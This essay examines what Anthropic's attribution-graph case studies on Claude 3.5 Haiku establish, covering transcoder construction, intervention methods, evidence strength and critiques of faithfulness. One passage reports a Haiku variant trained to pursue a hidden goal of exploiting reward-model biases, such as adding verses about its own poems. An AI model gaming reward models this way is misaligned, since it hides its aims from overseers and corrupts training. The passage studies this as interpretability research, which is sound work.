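# What the Claude 3.5 Haiku attribution graph case studies do and do not establish

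## How attribution graphs are built and how interventions test them

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a large language model that Anthropic released in October 2024 as the lightweight member of its Claude family. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published two companion papers on how such models work internally. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out a method for drawing an "attribution graph", a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one word of output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Haiku and reports that the model picks a rhyme before it writes the line, links two facts to reach a third, adds numbers along parallel routes, and has internal mechanisms that determine whether it answers a question, declines or makes something up.

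The papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Their graphs depict a more readable model that the researchers built to imitate Haiku, so the case for each finding depends on experiments in Haiku itself.

### The parts of a transformer

Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It takes in text as tokens and produces one new token at a time. Tokens are words, fragments of words or special characters such as a line break. At each token position, the model has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed.

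The model processes text with two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and an attention pattern shows how strongly each position draws on each earlier one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within a single position, using large collections of simple units called neurons. After the final layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

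Neurons make poor units for a diagram because most are hard to interpret, as a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

### Replacing neurons with features

Researchers get around this by training a second network that does the same job as the MLP layers but has parts that are easier to interpret. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. A transcoder approximates one MLP layer with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. These units are called features. Each is active on few inputs and often matches something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the start of an acronym.

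Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The feature activations at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ holds one pattern per feature and measures how strongly the stream matches it. JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The transcoder then estimates the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ by adding up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write there:

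$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is a decoder matrix, with a separate one for each pair of reading and writing layers.

Training minimises the sum of two quantities. The reconstruction loss is the squared gap between the estimate and the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

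The sparsity loss charges the transcoder for using features at all:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The tanh function is zero for an inactive feature and levels off at one for a strongly active feature, so the sum roughly counts the active features. The setting $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty, and $c$ controls how quickly it levels off. Neither loss measures whether the transcoder computes the right output in the same way as the original MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train for this directly, and critics have since built toy cases in which the two computations differ.

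The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. On average, 235 features are active at each token, and the normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. The researchers developed much of the method on a smaller 18-layer research model, "18L", whose best transcoder had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%. When that transcoder replaced 18L's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts that 18L completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which makes the test harder than one on ordinary text.

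### A copy that matches on one prompt

The replacement model picks the same word as the original model half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining any particular word. Its errors in early layers also feed into later ones and grow. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt they study, with two corrections. They fix the attention patterns, and the divisors used to rescale the residual stream, at their values from the original model's forward pass on that prompt. They also add an error term at every token position and layer, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate.

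The error terms now force the local replacement model's output to match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of construction, notes that the match holds only for the given input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for a further desirable property, that both models respond in the same way to the same change.

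Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the attention layers moved it. On some prompts, that is what most needs explaining. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns, but the March 2025 case studies did not use this method.

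### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: prompt tokens at the bottom, candidate output tokens at the top, active features in between, and error nodes, which represent the error terms. Error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs, and nobody can interpret them.

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

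where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is a "virtual weight". The name reflects the fact that no such number is stored anywhere in Haiku. It comes from multiplying the source's decoder vectors by the target's encoder vector, through every route that connects them without passing through another MLP:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell})^{T}\, J\, W_{enc,t}$$

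The matrix $J$, which differs for each writing layer $\ell$, combines those routes. Some run straight up the residual stream, and others go through attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Because the attention patterns and the rescaling are constants, each route is a multiplication, and the routes' effects add up without interacting.

This example shows the arithmetic with invented numbers and a residual stream of only two entries. Feature S reads at layer 3 with an activation of 5, and feature T reads at layer 6 at the same token. The example leaves out attention, so $J$ changes nothing. T's encoder vector is (0.2, 0.1). S writes (0.5, 0) at layer 3, (1, 0.5) at layer 4 and (0, 0.5) at layer 5. The dot products of these vectors with T's encoder vector are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05. They add up to a virtual weight of 0.40, and multiplying by S's activation gives an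 edge weight of 5 × 0.40 = 2.0.

Suppose T has three other inputs, also invented: −0.8 from a second feature, +0.5 from the token itself and +0.6 from an error node. The total is 2.3. If T's threshold is 1.5, T is active, and the graph accounts for all of its input except the 0.6 from the error node. Halving S's activation lowers the total to 1.3, which is below the threshold, so T switches off. Because T responds nonlinearly to the sum of its inputs, the effect of an intervention along a chain of several edges can be harder to predict than its effect across a single edge.

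### Pruning, labels and supernodes

Even for a short prompt the full graph can have millions of edges. To thin it out, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths, direct and indirect. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $A$ now denotes the resulting table of edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

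$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They keep the nodes that together carry about 80% of the influence on the output, then drop most of the remaining edges. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%. It cuts the edges about five-hundredfold. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand and describe them as arbitrary. For one acronym prompt the trade-off looked like this, where completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from surviving features and tokens, with removed nodes counted as errors:

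| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Because the method uses absolute values, a feature that strongly suppresses the eventual answer ranks as high as one that promotes it just as strongly. Lindsey and colleagues also tagged some nodes of interest in the Haiku graphs by hand so that pruning would keep them. A node in a published Haiku graph may therefore not have survived automatic pruning on its own.

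Researchers then interpret each surviving feature by looking at the text snippets on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Features near the input are easy to label, since many respond to a single word. Features near the output, with labels such as "say DAG", are also fairly easy. Those in the middle take more judgement. Ameisen and colleagues had a rare chance to check their labels in arithmetic, where they could plot a feature's activity over every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text snippets alone, and expected labels in fuzzier areas, such as refusals, to be worse.

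The final step is to group features into supernodes, the boxes in the published diagrams. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG", three separate features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. They go into one box because only the word's first letter matters here. Grouping is hard to avoid because features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. When the team collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve.

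Grouping is manual, and Ameisen and colleagues call it somewhat subjective. The automatic clustering they tried could not produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. Ameisen and colleagues did not score how coherent their groups are, and left readers to judge. They also did not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about maths. The 80% figure applies to the pruned graph, not to the simplified diagrams.

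In the Haiku studies, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effect of any intervention, so they could not change them to suit a result.

### Changing the model's activity

In an intervention, researchers raise, lower or swap features in the original model and record what changes. Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Haiku because its weights are not public, but Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the software for drawing the graphs available for open-weights models.

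Adding a feature's decoder vectors to the residual stream at each layer as the model runs is the simplest way to intervene, but it can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model layer 3 partly responds to layer 2. Adding the vector at layer 2 would then already produce part of the change at layer 3, and adding the vector at layer 3 would produce that part again.

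Constrained patching avoids this. The researchers first run the model normally and record the output of every MLP. They choose a feature or supernode, a multiplier for its activation, and an intervention layer. They then run the model again, replacing each MLP output up to the intervention layer with its recorded value plus the change that the altered feature would write there. Above that layer, the MLPs compute their outputs as usual from the inputs they receive. In their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed at their values from the first run.

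Setting the "Group" supernode to −1 times its normal value on the DAG prompt cut the probability 18L gave "DAG" from 99% to 1% and raised that of "ADA" to 85%. The model was still completing an acronym that began with N, D and A, or something close to it, but without the G.

### Which agreements carry information

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. In the invented example of features S and T, multiplying S by −1 changes it from 5 to −5, so the graph implies that T's input will fall by 10 × 0.40 = 4.0. If the intervention covers layers 3, 4 and 5, the experimenters themselves write S's whole altered contribution into the residual stream, and T's encoder then reads it. T's input must therefore fall by 4.0, even if Haiku's own MLPs would produce no such change.

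If the intervention stops after layer 4, the experimenters directly supply a fall of only 3.5. The other 0.5 should come from layer 5, where Haiku's real MLP runs on the disturbed input and may not respond as the transcoder does.

Lindsey and colleagues write that in Haiku, an intervention's effects on features before the intervention layer are guaranteed to match the graph's direct edges. Effects on later features may not match, either because mechanisms that the graph missed overwhelm a direct effect or because an indirect effect that runs through several features doesn't exist in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues likewise write that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed". If a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C and C promoting a word, then B is nearly guaranteed to fall when A is inhibited, so the test is whether C falls and the word's probability also falls.

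The method also hides some real effects. The recorded values overwrite what the MLPs would have output, so knock-on changes inside the patched range are at least partly lost. In 18L, the "Analytics" features act on the final "DAG" mostly through features in layer 13 and above. An intervention that extends over those layers blocks the path it is meant to test, so its effect on the output should shrink. An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range and lets such changes spread. But it needs repeated encoding and decoding, errors cascade, and Ameisen and colleagues consider it less suitable for checking a graph.

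The researchers therefore have to choose where the intervention stops, and they typically tried a range of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also chose strengths by trial. Setting a feature to zero was often too weak to change the output, so they used negative multiples. Suppressing the "say _A" supernode in 18L did little to the output at −1 but had a visible effect at −5. To add a feature that was absent from a prompt, they often needed activations well above its usual range. They attribute this to the features capturing only part of each mechanism, so that a stronger intervention is needed to make up for the rest. That is plausible, but while the experiments can show that an effect goes in the predicted direction, they provide little evidence about whether the edge weights are the right size. Ameisen and colleagues themselves call their validation very coarse.

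Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important source of validation. A measured fall in a "Texas" feature is informative only if the feature is labeled correctly and sits above the intervention layer. A change in the word Haiku writes is visible without relying on a feature label. The output also comes after every layer, so it reflects the unpatched part of the model, which could produce a result the graph doesn't predict.

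Output tests still differ in how strong their evidence is. A late feature labelled "say Austin" contributes almost directly to the score for "Austin", so turning it down will reduce that score for much the same reason that S had to affect T. The test is harder to pass when the feature is far from the output and the predicted change is specific. If the model gives a new word predicted from the graph, that is better evidence than if it only stops giving the old one, because a strong enough push in almost any direction can stop the model from giving its original answer.

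### Three strengths of evidence

Claims about Haiku's internal workings fall into three grades according to what the researchers did to check them.

- An *output-tested* claim has behind it an intervention that changed what Haiku wrote in the predicted way. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" features with "California" features in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".
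- A *feature-tested* claim has only an intervention that changed other features in the predicted way. How much this is worth depends on whether those features lay above the intervention layer.
- A *graph reading* has no intervention behind it. It rests on the labelled, pruned graph, and so on the assumption that the local replacement model works as Haiku does.

The grades apply to individual claims rather than whole case studies, because a study may show by experiment that a group of features controls the answer but use only the graph to describe how those features became active.

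Measuring features as well as outputs also helps show how supernodes are connected. When 18L completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" supernode or the "sport" supernode has a large effect on "basketball". That result alone leaves open whether one supernode feeds the other, but each suppression has a comparatively small effect on the other supernode, which points to two parallel routes.

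### Needed and enough

If an answer disappears when researchers suppress a feature, the model needed that feature to produce the answer, at least on that prompt. If adding a feature produces a new answer, the feature is enough to produce it, given everything else in the prompt. Neither result implies the other. For example, adding a feature can make the model produce a word even if that feature plays no part when the model normally produces the word.

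Suppression tests are known to miss causes when several are each sufficient alone, because removing one leaves another to produce the result (*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, 2024). Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in Haiku on almost every prompt they examined, so a suppression that changes nothing is weak evidence that a feature plays no role. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point, and do not require a mechanism to be strictly necessary to count as real.

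The same 2024 paper warns that dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. B can depend on A, and C on B, without C depending on A. Confirming two neighbouring edges separately therefore does not establish the path through both. That requires intervening at the start of the path and measuring at its end.

Setting a feature to a negative multiple of its value makes it harder to tell whether the model needed that feature. A multiple of −1, for example, removes the feature's contribution and adds an equal push in the opposite direction. If the answer changes at −1 but not at zero, the experiment shows that the model is sensitive to that direction in its activity, not that the answer depended on the feature being present. Swaps are also hard to interpret because they suppress one group of features and inject another in a single step. When "California" features replaced the "Texas"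 features, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which shows that the combined change was enough to redirect the answer. The experiments that suppressed the "Texas" features alone test whether Haiku needed them to say "Austin".

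## The case that the studies found real mechanisms

Lindsey and colleagues use attribution graphs to form hypotheses about Haiku's mechanisms, then test them by intervening in the model. If the effects match the graph, they gain confidence that it captured a real mechanism, though perhaps only part of one. They call the case studies "existence proofs", meaning concrete evidence that a specific mechanism operates in a certain context.

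### What an existence proof claims

One sound example is enough to show that a mechanism exists. If Haiku chose a rhyme in advance for a single couplet, then a language model can do that, even if Haiku doesn't do it in other poems. Lindsey and colleagues say that they make claims only about the examples they show, and that those examples probably involve other mechanisms they don't see. They think planning in poems is probably widespread, but say they don't intend to claim it.

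Lindsey and colleagues chose which case studies to publish and call them a biased sample, so the cases can't support a claim about how often Haiku plans. They can still support a claim that a mechanism exists, unless the selection could make a false mechanism look real. That could happen if, for instance, the team had run interventions on many prompts and published only the ones that worked. Lindsey and colleagues write that they "endeavored" to run the validation experiments only after choosing the case studies. If they kept to that, the experiments could have contradicted the proposed mechanisms, which answers much of the complaint that they picked their examples.

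*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* sometimes claims more than its case studies support. The introduction says that Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally, but a handful of chosen prompts can't show that it does so routinely. The broader claim that Haiku shares features across languages has better support, because the researchers compared the features active on a dataset of paragraphs with those active on French and Chinese translations. In the middle layers, translations of the same paragraph shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did.

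### Why specific swaps carry weight

The researchers fixed their labels and groupings in advance, but they could still try many intervention strengths and stopping layers. Some setting will disrupt almost any answer, but a setting that produces a particular alternative is much harder to find by accident. For example, Haiku answered "Sacramento" after the researchers swapped its "Texas" features for "California" features.

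The study of languages takes this further. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs suggested that Haiku handles the operation (find an opposite), the operand (small) and the language of the answer separately, so the researchers tried to change each without disturbing the others:

- They suppressed features for antonyms and added features for synonyms, which they had found on an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
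- They replaced features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the early features that register the language of the prompt. Haiku answered the same question in the new language.

Random damage is unlikely to change one part of an answer and leave the other two intact, let alone in three languages. The injected synonym features also probably did not carry the new answer with them, as a late "say Austin" feature would. They came from an English prompt, so the French word almost certainly came from Haiku's own processing of the French prompt.

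The researchers tested these claims about three groups of features against the model's output, but the claims don't extend to every connection between the groups. The synonym swap began to work at about four times the features' activation on the original English prompt, and the researchers used six times, so it gives little evidence of how much the features contribute at normal strength. The step from "opposite" to "large" also seems to depend on where attention heads attend, which the graphs can't show. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of "counterexample" that exposes a weakness in their method.

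Suppressing features can also produce a specific result. One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly elevated liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not name preeclampsia, but the graph contained features for it and, as an alternative, for bile disorders. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile disorders. The new answer fits the graph well, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report having predicted it. Explaining a symptom afterwards is easier than predicting it, so this is weaker evidence than the "Sacramento" result.

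Lindsey and colleagues also report that activating features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline a question about Michael Jordan, although the graph suggested it would. They call such failures uncommon across the case studies but don't give a success rate.

### What surprise adds

Several results surprised the researchers. They began the poetry study looking for evidence that Haiku improvises its rhymes, and considered planning only after they saw features for candidate rhyme words active before the line began. They also had not expected the overall structure of the addition circuits.

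Another surprise came from a variant of Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, though they had assumed that the variant would represent the biases only where they were relevant. When they presented the same texts without the dialogue format, the feature was active in only one of them.

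Lindsey and colleagues use the surprises mainly to argue that the method is useful. Simpler tools, such as a classifier trained to detect one chosen concept in a model's activity, require a researcher to guess the mechanism first, which is often the hard part. But the surprises also bear on whether the findings are true. Labelling and grouping features takes judgement, so researchers could easily find what they expected to find. If they expected improvisation but found planning, their expectations can't fully explain the result.

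But readers can't check what Lindsey and colleagues expected to find. They write that they "did not formally preregister hypotheses or perform a blinded comparison", and they call their own judgement on the matter subjective. Preregistration would have recorded their predictions before they drew the graphs. Without that record, readers can't tell how firmly they expected improvisation, or how many of their other expectations the graphs confirmed. The idea of planning was also not far-fetched, since earlier researchers had reported tentative signs that larger language models look ahead.

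To test the labelling, a second group could have labelled and grouped the same features without knowing the first group's hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues write that key mechanisms can "pop out in under ten minutes" to a trained eye. That speed is useful, but it is also a good reason to check whether another trained researcher would find the same mechanism.

Even a well-documented surprise could be an error introduced by the transcoder, since a distorted computation may look just as unexpected as a real discovery. Surprise is therefore a fair reason to explore with graphs but a weak reason to believe any particular graph. The interventions on planned rhymes would be equally strong evidence if the team had expected planning from the start. The same is true of the intervention on the hidden-goal model, which often added a verse about its own poem because it had learned that reward models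 favour this. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

### Where the public summary goes further

Anthropic published a summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), on the same day as the papers. It covers the same experiments, often in stronger terms.

| Subject | Research paper | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
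| The capital of the state containing Dallas | Two-step recall works alongside a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" | Haiku combines facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response" |
| Planning in poems | Features for planned words appeared in about half of the poems investigated | "Claude plans ahead", with no rate |
| What the team expected in poems | It looked for evidence of improvisation | It "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead" |
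| Induced invention about the unknown "Michael Batkin" | Haiku names a "seemingly random" sport, sometimes chess | Haiku answers chess "quite consistently!" |
| The cosine of a large number | The graph shows no real calculation, but the method could have missed one | There is "no evidence at all" of the calculation |
| Concepts shared across languages | Many features are shared, but English is the default output | Many features are shared, with no mention of an English default |

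Some of this is ordinary simplification for a wider audience. The Dallas wording is worse, because "rather than" rules out a shortcut that the researchers had found. The wording about expectations matters for the argument from surprise, because a team that tries and fails to show that a model doesn't plan has run a tougher test than a team that looks for improvisation and notices something else.

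The summary also misdescribes a natural hallucination. Anthropic writes that Haiku can hallucinate when it recognises a name but has no other information about the person. In the paper's example, Haiku wrongly credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known deep learning paper. Lindsey and colleagues explain this as a reasonable guess based on Haiku's stored information that he works on deep learning.

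Anthropic's blog post about the studies omits the admissions that the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried and that the team did not preregister its hypotheses. It does warn that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools. When Anthropic released its graph-drawing software two months later, it wrote that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

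Most of the stronger wording is about how often Haiku does something, or whether it does only that. An existence proof can't establish either, so the paper's account is more reliable where the two differ.

### How the Neuronpedia review judges the method

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published the review *The Circuits Research Landscape* on Neuronpedia, a website where people can draw and explore attribution graphs. The review's 18 authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire AI, EleutherAI and Decode Research. Four of them had also worked on the Haiku paper, so the review is well informed but not independent.

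Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who wrote its opening part, consider existing tools "imperfect" but good enough to answer many important questions. They say attribution graphs, used with well-chosen prompts and interventions, have uncovered new mechanisms in Haiku.

The review's most useful evidence comes from replication. Several groups built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. Hanna and Mueller also made a new finding in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, using fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", in which "the file" may be the thing changed or the start of a new clause. The model had features that track clause boundaries, and changing them altered how it continued the fragment.

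Johnny Lin, another of the review's authors, described interventions on an open model's answer to the Dallas question. Suppressing the "Texas" features changed the answer to the capital of New York, and adding a "California" feature changed it to Sacramento. Lin writes in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) that such results are "pretty strong evidence" for a proposed circuit, though not proof.

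The replications make it unlikely that the Haiku results came from a quirk of one model or one team's code. But they can't confirm what happens inside Haiku, and they rely on the same family of tools. If transcoders distort the computations they approximate, the distortion could reappear in every replication.

The reviewers think a transcoder sometimes "shatters" a smooth structure into many separate features, because its training encourages it to preserve information but not geometry. Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover the helix. They show "lookup table" features instead, each covering particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues listed the breadth of contexts in which Haiku uses such features as one of their surprises. The division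 into separate features may partly come from the transcoder.

Researchers at Goodfire ran into a similar problem in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. They studied the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which calls for a number above 11. The graph showed useful features, but many were very narrow, and the overall picture differed from what earlier researchers had found with other methods. The reviewers think the narrowness probably results from how sparse transcoders are trained.

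Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, who wrote the part on case studies, add that each graph resembles an execution trace, the record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but can't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. They write that in many cases there are so many error nodes that nobody can trace the important circuits.

Both of the larger companies behind the review have since changed their interpretability priorities. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of more direct practical use. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. These are judgements about which research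 is most useful now, and they do not change the evidence from the Haiku interventions.

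## The case that the graphs may describe the substitute model instead

A transcoder can reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers without computing them as the MLPs do. Its features could then have clear meanings and its graph could be easy to follow, even though the steps in the graph happen only in the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues write that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original MLPs, and so might give wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

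In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah (2025) traces the problem to researchers' switch from sparse autoencoders to transcoders in 2024. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few features. This description may be clumsy, but it won't mislead anyone as long as the features are clear and add up to the activity. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it implies an account of how the layer produces that output, and that account can be false. Olah thinks researchers underestimated the importance of this difference when they switched.

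In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) compare the transcoder to a model organism in biology, a manageable animal that stands in for the one researchers care about. If two mechanisms always give the same outputs, comparing outputs will make them look equally faithful. They grant that the interventions help, because researchers measure the effects in Haiku itself. But the features the researchers change still belong to the transcoder, so the problem is "reduced and not removed".

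### A toy model with a known mechanism

Nobody knows Haiku's true mechanisms, which makes it hard to catch a transcoder in an error. Olah therefore used a one-layer network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two ReLU units do this exactly, where ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

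For an input of −0.7, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. Each output depends only on its own input.

Olah trained transcoders to imitate this network. When each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, the transcoder recovered the two ReLU units almost perfectly. He then made one particular list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

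$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The product $p \cdot x$ is large when the input resembles $p$, and the constants $\lambda$ and $b$ set the feature's scale and threshold. When active, the feature outputs a multiple of $p$, which gives the correct answer because $p$ is its own absolute value. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it handles the repeated list with one active feature instead of three. Olah calls it a "datapoint feature", and nothing in the original network corresponds to it.

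As an invented example, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, and it correctly writes (1, 1, 1) in the first three places. If the second input is lowered to 0.8, the network returns (1, 0.8, 1), but the feature's activation falls to 2.8 − 2 = 0.8, so taken alone it writes (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). All three of its outputs drop, although only one input changed. A graph drawn for $p$ would therefore show the correct outputs but misidentify what causes them.

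Datapoint features need both repeated data and a sparsity penalty, and Olah found that the product of the two controlled whether they formed. Both conditions probably hold for Haiku's transcoder, since Anthropic trained it with a sparsity penalty and ordinary text contains many repeated passages, such as famous quotations. But language models memorise some passages too, and if Haiku has memorised a passage, a feature for it is faithful. Inspecting the feature does not show whether Haiku or the transcoder memorised the passage.

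Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute value network, each input affects only its own output, but the datapoint feature links all three inputs to all three outputs. When Olah penalised the transcoder for differences between its Jacobian and the network's, the datapoint feature disappeared, though some other features were slightly distorted. He offers this as a sign that the problem is tractable, but warns that a transcoder might lower the penalty without fixing the problem. Anthropic trained the Haiku transcoder without this penalty.

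### The reply that every step must match

Olah also gives a reason to expect the divergence to be limited. A transcoder has to match the model's true activity at every layer, using only one nonlinear step. He compares this to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms can sort a list, but two that must hold the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm.

The reply rules out a transcoder that reaches Haiku's answers through an entirely different series of internal states. It does not rule out one that computes an individual step differently, as the absolute value transcoder did. The reply is also weaker for the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic used on Haiku, because a feature that reads the residual stream at layer 3 can write to the MLP output at layer 20. The transcoder can then match the output at layer 20 without any feature that reads from the layers in between.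 A transcoder that matches every layer must reproduce Haiku's sequence of states, but it may still be wrong about which earlier state produced which later one.

### How a two-step circuit becomes a one-step circuit

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this error in a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

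$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The sum e + f is therefore 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The true circuit has two steps, and the network cannot give the answer without the second neuron.

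The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, then wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at once. Four others detected pairs that were equal. The transcoder thus replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders for comparison, whose features can write only to the output of their own layer. These learned the second step correctly and read only the intermediate values e, f, g and h.

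This happens because the sparsity penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vector across all the layers it writes to. A feature that writes to four layers with a strength of 1 in each has a decoder of length √4 = 2. It therefore counts only twice as much inside the penalty as a feature that writes to one layer, and the tanh function reduces the difference further. Once an early feature is active, the transcoder can use it for later layers with little added penalty, whereas activating a new feature in a later layer incurs the full penalty.

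Intervening in the original network might not expose the error. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the transcoder has one active feature, and its graph implies that suppressing this feature will remove the answer. If researchers suppress it in the first layer of the real network, e and g disappear, the real second layer receives too little input, and the answer disappears. The prediction succeeds even though the graph has left out a step. Removing e alone would be a better test, because it also turns the real network's answer to 0 even though the graph contains no link from e to i. But researchers who choose their experiments from the graph would have no reason to try it.

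### Signs of the same bias in language models

The toy network has 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is an easy solution. Real language has far too many combinations for a table to cover. The researchers say this may force transcoders to keep more of the intermediate steps, but their evidence from language models is preliminary.

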